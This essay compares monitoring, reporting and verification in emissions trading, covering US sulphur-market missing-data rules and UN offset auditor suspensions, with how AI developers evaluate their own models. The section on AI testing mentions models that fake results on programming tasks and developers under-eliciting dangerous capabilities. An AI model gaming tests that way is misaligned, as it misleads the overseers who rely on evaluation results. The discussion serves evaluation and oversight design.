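# Monitoring, reporting and verification in emissions trading as a model for AI evaluation

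## What it means to monitor, report and verify emissions, and why AI testing is compared with it

In emissions trading, a government sets a limit, called the cap, on the total amount of a pollutant that a group of companies may emit, and lets them trade the right to emit it. The regulator issues allowances up to the cap, each permitting its holder to emit one tonne. After every compliance period, usually a year, each company must surrender one allowance for each tonne it emitted. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply have a reason to do so and sell their spare allowances to companies for which cuts would be expensive. If the system works, total emissions stay under the cap and the cuts happen where they cost least.

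The US sulphur market of the 1990s ran on this principle, and the EU Emissions Trading System has applied it to greenhouse gases since 2005. Greenhouse gas schemes measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a tonne of methane counts as the number of tonnes of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (Dünnenberger, Astrera and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Bank count of 80 emissions trading systems and carbon taxes in early 2025, covering roughly 28% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Some trading systems set no fixed total and instead tie a company's obligation to its output, so the company must report its production correctly as well as its emissions.

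All these schemes depend on knowing how much each plant emitted. The operator (the company that runs the plant) knows this best, but it also pays for the emissions and saves money on every tonne it leaves out of its report. In an ordinary sale, the customer has a reason to check the weight of the goods, but no customer receives a plant's emissions, and the harm they cause is spread over everyone.

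### The three steps and who carries them out

Monitoring, reporting and verification, or MRV, is the usual answer to this problem. Someone measures a quantity, reports it to an authority, and has the report checked. ICAP's *MRV & Enforcement*, a short guide from an international forum of governments interested in emissions trading, describes the aim as guaranteeing that a "ton is always a ton", whichever plant emitted it.

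The operator monitors its emissions by measuring or calculating them. To measure them, it can install a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS), a set of instruments in the chimney that automatically record pollutant concentration and gas flow. To calculate them, it multiplies the amount of fuel it burned by an emission factor, which is the quantity of gas that each unit of fuel gives off. A plant that burns 40,000 tonnes of coal in a year, at 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal, has emitted 100,000 tonnes. According to Dünnenberger and colleagues, most systems reserve CEMS for the largest or most variable sources, because the equipment is costly, and let the rest calculate. A calculated total is only as accurate as its inputs. If the operator in this example used a factor of 2.475 instead of 2.5, its reported total would be 1,000 tonnes too low, and the error would not be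 visible at the chimney.

Some gases are also harder to measure than others. Carbon dioxide from combustion can be calculated fairly directly from the fuel burned. Methane leaks and the gases released by chemical reactions in cement or aluminium production are harder to quantify, and Dünnenberger and colleagues add that they are also harder to verify.

Reporting means sending the emissions figures to the regulator in a standard format by a set date, along with the methods, data sources and assumptions behind them. In a mature system, the operator must use the methods set out in a monitoring plan that the regulator approved before the year began.

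Verification is the independent check. In most compliance systems an outside company, the verifier, examines the report and states whether it is accurate, complete and consistent. The verifier does not normally measure the plant's emissions all over again. It tests the operator's data and the controls that produced them, and how much that is worth depends on two settings that Dünnenberger and colleagues describe:

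- The level of assurance. Under "reasonable assurance", which the EU system requires, the verifier does enough detailed testing to state that the report is free from material error. Under the lighter "limited assurance", common in voluntary markets, it states only that it came across nothing wrong.
- Materiality, the size of error above which a verifier may not declare a report satisfactory. Errors below the threshold can pass, singly or added together.

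An accreditation body certifies that the verifier is competent and impartial, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. The regulator writes the rules, approves monitoring plans, receives the verified reports and punishes operators that break the rules. Not every scheme divides the work this way. ICAP mentions government inspectors as an alternative to private verifiers, and some of the regulators that Dünnenberger and colleagues studied verify the riskier reports themselves. Operators generally pay for private verification. An arrangement in which the audited party chooses and pays its auditor is usually called client-pays auditing, and it is the most obvious weak point in the design.

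### Tonnes emitted and tonnes avoided

Besides allowances, which cover gas that a plant actually emitted, carbon markets trade offset credits. Each credit is a claim that a project, such as protecting a forest or handing out efficient cooking stoves, avoided or removed one tonne of emissions compared with what would otherwise have happened. Where a scheme accepts offset credits in place of allowances, a company can emit more than its allowances permit, on the grounds that someone else has emitted that much less.

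The number of credits equals the baseline, which is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project, minus the actual emissions. A verifier can investigate the actual emissions in much the same way as at a power plant. Nobody can observe the baseline, because it describes a world in which the project never happened. Evidence such as how fast similar forests nearby disappeared can make a baseline more or less believable, but no later measurement can show whether it was right.

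Because credits are calculated by subtracting actual emissions from the baseline, a small error in the baseline can cause a large error in the credits. Suppose a project has a baseline of 50,000 tonnes and actual emissions of 40,000, and so earns 10,000 credits. If emissions without the project would have been 45,000 tonnes, the baseline was only 11% too high, but half the credits represent no real reduction. This would be true even if the verifier had confirmed the 40,000 tonnes exactly.

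Offset programmes therefore require more of their verifiers. Dünnenberger and colleagues describe a process in which an accredited body first validates the project's design and later confirms that the claimed reductions took place. The body has to consider additionality (whether the activity would have gone ahead without the income from credits), leakage (whether emissions may shift elsewhere, for example if loggers move to the next valley) and reversal (whether the reductions may be undone, for example if a protected forest burns down). In the voluntary market, where companies buy credits without a legal duty to do so, private organisations set these rules, accredit the verifiers and run the registries that record who owns which credit.

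The verification of emitted tonnes and the verification of avoided tonnes should therefore be judged separately. A good record in checking emitted tonnes is little evidence that avoided tonnes are checked well, and a scandal over forest credits is weak evidence that power stations are audited badly.

### What a missing tonne is worth

EU allowance futures traded at €84.28 a tonne on 2 December 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *荷兰天然气期货涨超4.5%* (2026), a market bulletin from a Chinese business daily. At that price, a plant that emits 100,000 tonnes a year owes allowances worth about €8.4 million. Underreporting its emissions by 1% would save it about €84,000, and underreporting them by 10% would save it about €843,000.

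The price moves a good deal within a year. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's financial markets supervisor, recorded in ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026) an average of €74 in 2025, a high of €90 in January 2026 and a low of €64 that March. The temptation moves with it:

| Allowance price | Gain from hiding 1% (1,000 tonnes) | Gain from hiding 10% (10,000 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
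| €64 (low, March 2026) | €64,000 | €640,000 |
| €84.28 (2 December 2026) | €84,280 | €842,800 |
| €90 (high, January 2026) | €90,000 | €900,000 |

A plant gains by under-reporting its emissions even if it received its allowances free, as many EU plants do, because it can sell any that it does not have to surrender. Small errors also add up when many plants make them. ESMA puts verified emissions in the EU system at a little over a billion tonnes for 2025, so if every plant under-reported by 1%, more than ten million tonnes would not be counted against the cap. Allowances for those tonnes would be worth more than €840 million at the December price.

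Whether cheating pays depends on the odds of being caught. Suppose an operator caught filing a false report must surrender the missing allowances and pay a fine. Let P be the allowance price, F the fine per tonne and q the probability of discovery. Each hidden tonne then brings an expected gain of (1 − q)P − qF, which is positive whenever q is less than P/(P + F). If the fine equals the price, the authorities must catch more than half of all false reports to make honesty cheaper. If the fine is nine times the price, they need to catch only a little over one in ten. This crude model ignores prison sentences and reputation, but it shows that verification deters cheating by raising q. It also shows that when the allowance price rises, verifiers must catch a larger share of false reports unless the penalties rise too.

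Sellers and buyers of offset credits are both tempted to let emission reductions be overstated. A generous baseline gives the seller more credits to sell, and a buyer who only wants to show that it holds enough credits loses nothing if some of them don't represent real reductions.

### How AI developers test their own models

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models also produce numbers about themselves that others rely on. These come from evaluations, and two kinds of evaluation matter most for safety.

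A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially something dangerous. For example, testers might set up a computer network with known security flaws and count how many the model exploits. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might set a hard programming task, leave open an easy way to fake the result, and count how often the model fakes it. A model can score high on one kind of test and low on the other. It may be able to break into a network but rarely try to without instructions, and a fairly weak model may cheat at every opportunity.

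Developers run most of these evaluations on their own models. This is practical, because the developer has the model before anyone else does, along with the computing power and the staff who know its peculiarities. But the developer has a stake in the results. A finding that a model could help someone make a weapon, or that it often deceives its users, may delay a release or oblige the company to add expensive safeguards. (For harmless abilities the incentive is reversed, and companies advertise high scores.) The same company chooses the tasks, decides when to stop testing and, unless a law or a contract provides otherwise, decides what to publish.

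A developer can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything. A model's test score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its full ability by trying different instructions, giving it software tools or allowing it more attempts. A team that spends an afternoon on a dangerous-capability test will probably record a lower score than a team that spends a month, though both report truthfully what they saw. Limited elicitation is the closest equivalent in AI testing to the coal plant's slightly low emission factor. The benefit of a lower score can't be priced per tonne, but a few months' delay to a major model could easily cost its developer far more than €843,000.

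### The proposal and its two alternatives

One possible remedy is to model AI testing on emissions trading. Developers would still run the tests, as operators measure their own emissions, but they would have to follow a test plan that a regulator had already approved. Accredited outsiders would check the results before anyone relied on them. Parts of this already exist, since laws and agreements began in 2026 to require outside auditors for some developers.

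The two main alternatives are for a government to test the models itself or for bodies independent of the developers to do all the testing, with the developers supplying only access.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), split any audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In emissions trading, the regulator controls the method, the operator collects the evidence and the verifier judges it. The proposal for AI divides the work in the same way. Both alternatives take the collecting of evidence away from the developer. This removes the developer's chance to go easy on the model, but somebody else must then have the skill, computing power and access to do the job.

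Stein and colleagues also compare four kinds of auditor that might do the work. Internal auditors have full access and know the product, but they serve the company's interests. Auditors selected by the audited company are flexible and can draw on specialists, but they have a motive to be lenient so that the company hires them again. Auditors appointed by a public authority have the opposite motive, because they have to do good work to be chosen next time. Government bodies are the most independent and can obtain security clearances and legal powers of access, but they are slow to add staff and money. These are idealised types, and Stein and colleagues concede that in practice many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest too, for instance because they also sell consulting services.

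Stein and colleagues recommend dividing the work between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies should take a direct part in the evaluations most critical to safety, especially "white-box" and "gray-box" ones, in which the tester can see all or some of the model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle "black-box" tests, in which the tester only sends the model inputs and reads the outputs, and could also audit a developer's security and management. Stein and colleagues think the public bodies might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU.

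The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Stein and colleagues surveyed nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft certification, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They found that governments tend to be more involved in auditing where the risks are serious and uncertain, the information is sensitive and a few firms dominate the market. They did not measure whether the audits worked, but assumed that a regime works when the type of auditor suits the conditions of the industry. Emissions trading was not among their nine cases, but it has produced three decades of data on companies measuring their own emissions under outside checks, including hourly instrument readings from some chimneys.

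## Stack instruments and missing-data rules in the US sulphur market, from 1990

The hourly readings come from power stations in the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 by amending the Clean Air Act. The program aims to reduce acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from burning fuel react in the atmosphere. It capped sulphur dioxide from power stations in the 48 contiguous states, and trading began in 1995. It covers units that burn fossil fuel and serve a generator of more than 25 megawatts. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the program. Each allowance permits the emission of one US ton (907 kg) of sulphur dioxide.

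The law also required the plants to monitor their emissions continuously. Occasional samples can be enough to check whether a plant stays below a permitted emission rate, but trading under a cap needs a complete record for every plant. Schreifels (2012), in *Emission monitoring, reporting, and verification (MRV) for U.S. cap and trade programs*, a set of EPA slides, gives two reasons: the environmental goal depends on the sum of all emissions, and each operator has to pay for every ton. Emissions during start-up, shutdown and breakdown therefore count too.

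Operators could have calculated their emissions from fuel use, but the composition of coal varies and many ways of measuring coal consumption are inaccurate. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, 2006) describes how the EPA set different methods for different sources. Coal plants must use a continuous emission monitoring system (CEMS). Oil and gas plants may instead meter and sample their fuel, and the smallest emitters may multiply their fuel use by a default emission rate that the EPA has deliberately set too high.

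### From concentration to tons

A coal plant's CEMS has separate instruments for sulphur dioxide concentration and gas flow, and multiplying the two readings gives the hourly mass:

E = K × C × Q

Here E is the emission in pounds per hour, C is the concentration in parts per million (ppm), Q is the flow in standard cubic feet per hour, and K is a constant, 1.66 × 10⁻⁷, that converts the volume of sulphur dioxide into weight. A plant with a concentration of 400 ppm and a flow of 60 million cubic feet per hour emits 3,984 pounds, or about two tons, in that hour. A 5% error in either instrument produces a 5% error in the total.

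Operators calibrate the instruments with gases of known concentration. A test team also takes its own measurements in the stack by an EPA reference method and compares them with the plant's readings. The result, called "relative accuracy", is a percentage error, so lower is better, and the normal limit is 10%. Plants repeat the test twice a year, or once a year if they achieve 7.5% or better. Schakenbach and colleagues report average results of 2.5% or better.

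The limit was harder to meet at first. Few plants had flow monitors before 1993, and the EPA's field trials suggested that 15% was achievable immediately and 10% with some refinement. The agency gave the industry until 2000 to reach 10%. Many companies said this was impossible, but flow monitors averaged 3.3% in 2000.

The same test data are used to check for bias. If the plant's monitor reads lower than the reference method by more than chance would explain, the operator must scale up its later readings. For example, if the reference method averages 400 ppm and the monitor averages 380, the correction factor is 1 + 20/380, or about 1.05. The operator cannot scale down readings from a monitor that reads too high, so the operator gains from repairing the instrument in both cases.

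### Who checks the reports

Every quarter the operator sends the EPA its hourly data and test results in a standard electronic format. EPA software checks the format and recalculates the hourly figures. Operators can run the same software before they submit, which removes most careless errors. Schakenbach and colleagues mention other tools that the agency does not share. One of them searches for statistical anomalies, such as a plant whose reported heat input correlates poorly with its electricity output, and lists sites for field audits.

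No accredited private company signs off the annual total, because the regulator does most of the checking itself. But the programme does contain a version of client-pays auditing, since the instruments are tested by the plant's own staff or by contractors it pays. Operators must announce the tests in advance so that the EPA and state agencies can send observers. A responsible company representative must certify the data under penalty of fine or imprisonment.

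### What a missing hour costs

When a monitor breaks down, fails a test or needs maintenance, the EPA requires the operator to fill the missing hours with a conservative default value, which becomes less favourable to the operator as the monitor's record worsens. Leaving those hours out, counting them as zero or filling them with an average would give some operators a reason to let the monitor fail when emissions are high.

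The rule for sulphur dioxide is in section 75.33 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the government's online text as of August 2026, bases the substitute value on the length of the gap and the monitor's availability, which is normally the share of the plant's last 8,760 operating hours with valid data. The right-hand column below gives an example for an invented plant whose concentration was about 400 ppm just before and just after the gap.

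| Availability | Length of gap | Substitute for each missing hour | Example plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after | 400 ppm |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher | 480 ppm |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after | 400 ppm |
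| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher | 520 ppm |
| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | 600 ppm |
| Under 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration | 1,200 ppm |

The 90th percentile is the value that 90% of the readings do not exceed. The maximum potential concentration is a worst-case value for the fuel the plant burns, regardless of what the plant has measured.

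Suppose a well-kept sulphur dioxide monitor fails while the flow monitor keeps showing 60 million cubic feet per hour. If the failure lasts six hours, the operator reports 400 ppm, or about 12 tons, which is probably close to the truth. If it lasts 48 hours, the operator must report 480 ppm, which gives 114.7 tons instead of the 95.6 tons that 400 ppm would have given. The operator then needs 19 extra allowances, which would cost about $5,700 at a 2004 price of $300 each.

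If the monitor was available only 75% of the time, the same 48 hours count at 1,200 ppm. The operator must report 286.8 tons and surrender 191 more allowances than it probably should, at a cost of about $57,000. Even a six-hour gap counts as 36 tons instead of 12. Because availability is calculated over a full year of operation, the plant can't escape this rate by running the monitor properly for a week.

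Missing flow readings follow a similar ladder, based on the last 2,160 valid hours at a comparable load. Some plants measure oxygen to work out how much fuel they burned. A low oxygen reading implies more fuel, so the ladder for oxygen runs the other way and ends at the minimum, the unfavourable figure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), an operator can avoid substitution by installing a certified backup monitor.

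### When a default value works

A missing-data rule works only if the substitute concentration is higher than the one the operator privately expects to measure. If the substitute is lower, a missing hour saves the operator money. The comparison applies to each particular hour, so a default well above the plant's annual average is still too low if the operator knows that concentrations over the next few hours will be even higher. A default for an untested AI capability would have to meet the same condition.

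The mildest missing-data rules sometimes let an operator gain by switching off the monitor. An operator who expected a brief surge in emissions could switch it off, wait for the surge to pass and report the average of the ordinary hours before and after. A monitor can miss 438 of the 8,760 hours in a year before its availability drops below 95%, which leaves some room for this. The EPA accepted this weakness to avoid punishing routine maintenance, but an operator whose monitor falls below 95% moves to a harsher rule.

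The danger is greatest at plants with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the gas before it leaves the stack. Past readings at such a plant are low because the scrubber was working, so they are a poor guide to emissions when it fails. The regulation therefore requires proof before a plant can use the milder substitute values. When monitor availability is between 80% and 90%, for example, a plant may use its highest recent reading with the scrubber on only if it can show that the scrubber was working properly during the gap.

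A default value also protects only against missing readings. False readings from an instrument that keeps running are a separate problem, which became serious in China.

### The compliance record

Schakenbach and colleagues put overall compliance above 99% for the Acid Rain Program and a later market in nitrogen oxides. They counted nine enforcement cases related to monitoring in ten years. In 2004, four of the Acid Rain Program's 3,391 units together emitted 465 tons more than their allowances covered. Their owners paid an automatic penalty of $2,963 a ton, about $1.4 million in total, and had to make up the missing tons the following year. Buying the missing allowances would have cost $139,500. With a fine nearly ten times the allowance price, a detection rate of about 9% is enough to make complying cheaper than cheating under the simple model in the previous section.

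The three authors worked for the EPA office that ran the programme, and their compliance rate reflects only the violations that somebody found. Missing data is easier to observe. EPA (2021) examined 181 million hourly values from 3,963 units between 2015 and 2019 and found that operators had substituted 0.6% of them. The share was 0.9% for sulphur dioxide concentration and 1.1% for flow. About 42% of the substituted values came from the harshest group of methods, which were highly likely to overstate emissions.

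These figures fit the claim that operators maintain their monitors because missing data costs them money. They don't prove it, because no comparable group of US power stations used the same instruments without the penalty. Reliable equipment, frequent tests and the threat of prosecution may explain part of the result.

### What happens where gaps cost nothing

The nearest comparison is outdoor air monitoring under another part of the Clean Air Act. State and local agencies measure air quality, and the EPA uses their data to decide whether each area meets national standards. An area that fails must adopt expensive controls. Yet many monitors for fine particles have run only every third or sixth day, on dates the EPA publishes in advance. Monitors that should run daily can usually miss up to a quarter of their required readings without consequence, and the EPA generally ignores the missing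 days.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared satellite readings of airborne particles on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six between 2001 and 2013. The readings were 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% in places where particle levels in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and almost zero where the air had recently been clean.

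Nothing in nature follows a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the most plausible cause. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to respond to the calendar, either around sites that measured every day or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap was about 2.1% before closure and disappeared afterwards, because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. Local governments may have helped to coordinate the response. They were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running.

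Zou studied gaps that the EPA had scheduled, and Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked at unscheduled ones in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. They started with a particle monitor on a Jersey City fire station that stopped for 13 days in September 2013, around the time officials deliberately caused huge traffic jams near the George Washington Bridge. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The researchers asked whether the monitor also tended to stop when local authorities expected bad air, using the authorities' pollution alerts as evidence of their expectations.

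The monitor's rate of valid data, usually 88%, fell by 10 percentage points around the time of 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014. On the day of an alert, it fell by almost 29 points, or about a third. To see how often chance would produce such a pattern, the researchers moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, and only 1.4% of these random versions gave a result as extreme as the real one.

Mu and colleagues then ran the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159. At their threshold, chance alone would flag about 68, so a flag on a single monitor is weak evidence. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because the excess came from monitors that recorded less data around alerts, and flagged monitors were more common in counties that violated the air standards. They also clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, and 23 of the 86 monitors in the Phoenix area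 were flagged. Monitors without a flag showed no drop around alerts, which suggests that most agencies were not cutting back monitoring at those times. EPA officials offered the researchers an innocent explanation, that agencies take monitors down for maintenance to prepare for a bad spell, though this would still mean that the monitors missed the pollution the agencies were preparing for.

A later official study supports the general finding but differs on some details. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) used modelled particle levels at 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 4% higher when daily monitors were offline and about 9% higher when three-day monitors were offline, but the result for six-day monitors was inconclusive. Zou had found a clear effect at six-day sites and no statistically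 significant effect at three-day sites, so the studies differ on which schedule people exploit. One possible reason is that the model behind the official figures relies partly on ground monitors, so a missing reading might itself change the estimate.

The EPA Office of Inspector General found no malicious behaviour at any specific site, and industry representatives had told the EPA that timing production around the monitors would not be economical. The agency still accepted both of the report's recommendations, agreeing to restrict circulation of the sampling calendar and to screen regularly for suspicious gaps with satellite or other independent data.

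The studies show that some people exploit gaps in monitoring even when they benefit only indirectly. A power company would benefit directly if gaps in its stack readings cost it nothing, because it would save money on every ton it emitted during them. The studies don't show how power companies would respond to that incentive, though, because the outdoor monitors belong to public agencies, and many of them need a technician to collect a filter by hand.

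Mu and colleagues cite the Acid Rain Program as a model and suggest a milder version for outdoor air. The EPA would fill each gap with an average of readings from monitors within 20 miles, giving more weight to the nearest. This method explained 81% of the variation in known readings but could fill only 39% of the gaps. Because the estimates would be neutral, they would remove most of the incentive to skip monitoring on polluted days without adding a penalty.

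### Default values in later schemes

The US rule for reporting greenhouse gases adopted the sulphur market's procedure for missing data. Plants that already reported under the older programme had to use the same substitutes for missing carbon dioxide and flow readings, according to the text reproduced by J. J. Keller (2023), a publisher of compliance guides.

The EU has a simpler version in its Monitoring and Reporting Regulation. Operators must fill in missing data with a conservative estimate, which for gaps in continuous concentration readings is the mean plus twice the standard deviation. If the example plant averaged 400 ppm with a standard deviation of 60, it would report 520 ppm for each missing hour. This is harsher than the US rule for a brief gap at a well-kept monitor, but much milder for a monitor that is often out of order, because the formula ignores the monitor's past availability.

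Default values matter more in the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, which charges importers of goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser for the emissions from making them. The charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026. An importer can declare the producer's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has checked them. Otherwise, it must use a default for the product and country of origin. Under rules the European Commission adopted in December 2025, most defaults carry a mark-up of 10% for 2026, 20% for 2027 and 30% from 2028, but the mark-up for fertilisers is 1%.

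Setting the default at a marked-up average works less well than setting it at the maximum potential value. Suppose a country's steel mills emit an average of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. A 10% mark-up makes the default 2.2 tonnes, so a mill that emits 1.8 has a good reason to have its emissions verified, but a mill that emits 2.5 does better by providing no data. A 30% mark-up would raise the default to 2.6 tonnes, and that mill would also gain from verification, though one that emits more than 2.6 would not.

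Importers object that the mark-ups penalise them for missing data that only their suppliers can collect, and that the Commission published the figures only weeks before they took effect. The sulphur market differs on the first point, because an American power company can avoid the default by repairing its own monitor. An importer has to persuade a foreign mill to measure its emissions and pay a verifier, or find another supplier. A small importer may be unable to do either, and then the default raises its costs without producing better data.

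## The Clean Development Mechanism and its suspended auditors, 2001 to 2012

In the US sulphur market, instruments measure gas in a chimney and the regulator checks the figures. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations offset scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, had to estimate the emissions that projects avoided, and it relied on private companies for much of the checking. Projects in developing countries earned offset credits, which richer countries with emission limits and companies in the EU system could use in place of their own cuts. Governments set up the CDM's Executive Board in 2001. By late 2008, the Board had registered 1,186 projects, issued nearly 203 million credits and accredited 19 auditors, according to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC).

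### How a project earned credits

A developer, such as a company planning a wind farm in China, first wrote a project design document. The document described the project, estimated its baseline using a method the Board had approved, and explained how the developer would monitor the results. An auditor then validated the project by publishing the document for comment and checking it against the rules. If satisfied, the auditor asked the Board to register the project. The Board could register it automatically, demand corrections, open a review or refuse.

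Once the project was running, the developer measured its performance and wrote a monitoring report. An auditor verified the report and asked the Board to issue one credit for each tonne of reductions.

These auditors were officially called "designated operational entities". The Board accredited each of them for some or all of 15 fields, such as energy industries or waste disposal. Developers chose and paid them, as *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)* (Schneider and Mohr, 2010) explains. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, produced that report for the conservation group WWF. The CDM therefore relied on client-pays auditing, as most of the voluntary market still does. Green's *Delegation and Accountability in the Clean Development Mechanism* adds that so few firms were qualified that they might collude, and that new ones took a long time to gain accreditation.

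### Why additionality calls for judgement

To decide whether a project was additional, the auditor had to judge whether the developer would have gone ahead without income from credits. The usual evidence was an investment analysis, which compared the project's expected return without credits with the return investors normally require.

Suppose a dam costs $100 million to build, costs almost nothing to run and will sell $12 million of electricity a year for 30 years. Its return is about 11.5% a year. If investors require 10%, somebody would probably build it anyway, so it is not additional. If the developer forecasts 20% less electricity, annual income falls to $9.6 million and the return to just under 9%, so the same dam counts as additional.

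Schneider and Mohr found several Chinese hydropower projects whose investment analyses assumed that 20–25% of the electricity generated would never reach the grid. Board members, auditors and UN officials told the two researchers that manipulated investment analyses were a key problem. An auditor could ask for evidence for each figure, but the developer knew the project better and had prepared the forecast.

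Government policy made the question harder. A 2005 rule let developers ignore government subsidies for clean technology introduced after 2001. Counting these subsidies against a project would have given governments a reason not to offer them, but ignoring them let in projects that the subsidies had already made profitable. Schneider and Mohr thought this dilemma might be impossible to solve.

The Board also suspected that Chinese authorities had cut the guaranteed price of wind power because credits would make up the difference, and it rejected 14 wind projects whose developers could not show otherwise. In July 2010, the Board stopped work on general guidelines and decided to judge the effect of policies case by case, according to its *Fifty-Fifth Meeting Report* (2010).

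### The four suspensions

Between November 2008 and March 2010, the Board suspended four auditors on much the same terms. A suspended firm could answer questions about requests it had already submitted and continue work under existing contracts, but it could not publish new project documents or submit new requests for registration or credits. It had six months to correct its faults, and inspectors had to confirm the corrections on site. None of the four decisions cancelled credits the Board had already issued.

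| Auditor | Suspended | Reinstated | Length | Fields | Checks after reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV (Norway) | 28 November 2008 | 13 February 2009 | 11 weeks | All | Visit within three months; review of five randomly chosen projects |
| SGS United Kingdom | 11 September 2009 | 4 December 2009 | 12 weeks | All | Visit within three months |
| TÜV SÜD (Germany) | 26 March 2010 | 30 July 2010 | 18 weeks | All | Assessment within three months |
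| Korea Energy Management Corporation | 26 March 2010 | 30 July 2010 | 18 weeks | 12 of 15 | Three further performance assessments |

DNV was one of the largest auditors, with about half of all validations according to International Rivers' *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended*, a post by a campaign group. The CDM Executive Board ordered a spot check of DNV's Oslo office, and the Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* gives five faults. DNV had not worked out what expertise each technical area required. It had no fixed schedule for internal audits and had not followed up problems that earlier audits had found. In a sample of five projects, the inspectors found no written evidence that the named experts had contributed to the validation. DNV also could not show why it had approved some reports, and one person who had approved a verification was not qualified to do so.

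DNV replied that one requirement was unclear and that its procedures did not require it to document certain steps. The CDM Executive Board was not persuaded and suspended DNV, as its *Forty-Fourth Meeting Report* (2008) records. At the same meeting, the Japan Consulting Institute avoided suspension by providing detailed evidence that it had already corrected its faults.

The CDM Executive Board reinstated DNV at its forty-fifth meeting (*Forty-Fifth Meeting Report*, 2009). At the same meeting, it rejected five projects, all audited by DNV, according to International Rivers' *DNV's Accreditation Reinstated*. In March 2009 the Board re-accredited DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD for three years in all 15 fields (*Forty-sixth meeting* report). It suspended SGS within six months of that decision and TÜV SÜD after about a year.

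SGS had verified almost half of the scheme's emission reductions, according to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009), a trade-press report. The CDM Executive Board ordered a spot check because SGS had submitted information about one project that conflicted with its earlier submission, although the Board did not think this had affected the number of credits. The Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-Conformities and Identified Corrective Actions* lists six faults. Two were that SGS's internal reviewers had missed the inconsistencies and that the firm had approved staff as experts mainly because they had taken part in earlier audits, although the rules required working experience in the field.

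SGS told the CDM Executive Board that it would finish its corrections by the end of October. The Board suspended SGS anyway because nobody had yet checked the corrections. The Board's *Forty-Ninth Meeting Report* (2009) gives the terms of the suspension, and its *Fifty-First Meeting Report* (2009) records the reinstatement.

The findings against TÜV SÜD were more serious. Inspectors examined several projects the firm had withdrawn and concluded that it had given some of them a positive opinion despite its own concerns about additionality. The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* says this cast doubt on the firm's ability to give an opinion free from "undue pressure". TÜV SÜD also accepted three months' experience in a technical area as enough for its staff. It appealed, but the panel found its objections unsubstantiated.

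Carbon Market Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension* (2010) reports that the suspended firm put a document for Plantar, a Brazilian project, up for public comment on 15 April, less than three weeks after the Board had forbidden it to do so. The Board had earlier reviewed the project because its first comment period was too short. TÜV SÜD may have relied on a clause that let it supply documents the Board had requested in a previous review, but few campaigners were watching for new documents from a suspended auditor.

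When the Korea Energy Management Corporation applied to renew its accreditation, it had not fully adopted the CDM Executive Board's new auditing manual, and it accepted experience in energy auditing alone as a qualification. The Board suspended it, but *Korea Energy Management Corporation Modalities of the Suspension* let it continue in three fields, including energy industries and energy demand. Four months earlier, the Board had noted that the corporation had passed a performance assessment.

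### Ratings and new rules

Schneider and Mohr graded the auditors by what the Board did with projects the auditors had approved. They examined 915 projects that had requested registration between April 2008 and March 2010, and rated the five firms with at least 40 projects on which the Board had made a decision. On a scale from A to F, TÜV NORD received a D; DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD each received an E+; and Bureau Veritas received an F. The Board had automatically registered only 36% of the projects, down from 41% in the institute's 2009 rating. It had demanded corrections to 57% and rejected 7%. It cited failure to demonstrate additionality in about 80% of the rejections.

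These grades measure how often the Board agreed with the auditors. When an auditor and the Board both wrongly accepted a project, the auditor's grade improved. Schneider and Mohr acknowledge that the fall in automatic registrations may also mean that the Board had become stricter. Auditors complained that new guidance appeared at nearly every meeting and that the Board treated similar projects differently.

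The Board had begun to change its rules before the first suspension. It adopted a Validation and Verification Manual at the meeting that suspended DNV, and an accreditation standard the following July. In March 2010 it set thresholds for continuously monitoring auditors, described in the CDM Executive Board's *Fifty-Third Meeting Report* (2010). UN staff would give each fault in a request a weight from 1 to 5, then divide the total by the auditor's number of requests to get a score. For registration requests, a score of 0.5 would require the auditor to investigate the causes, and 3.0 would lead to a proposal for a spot check.

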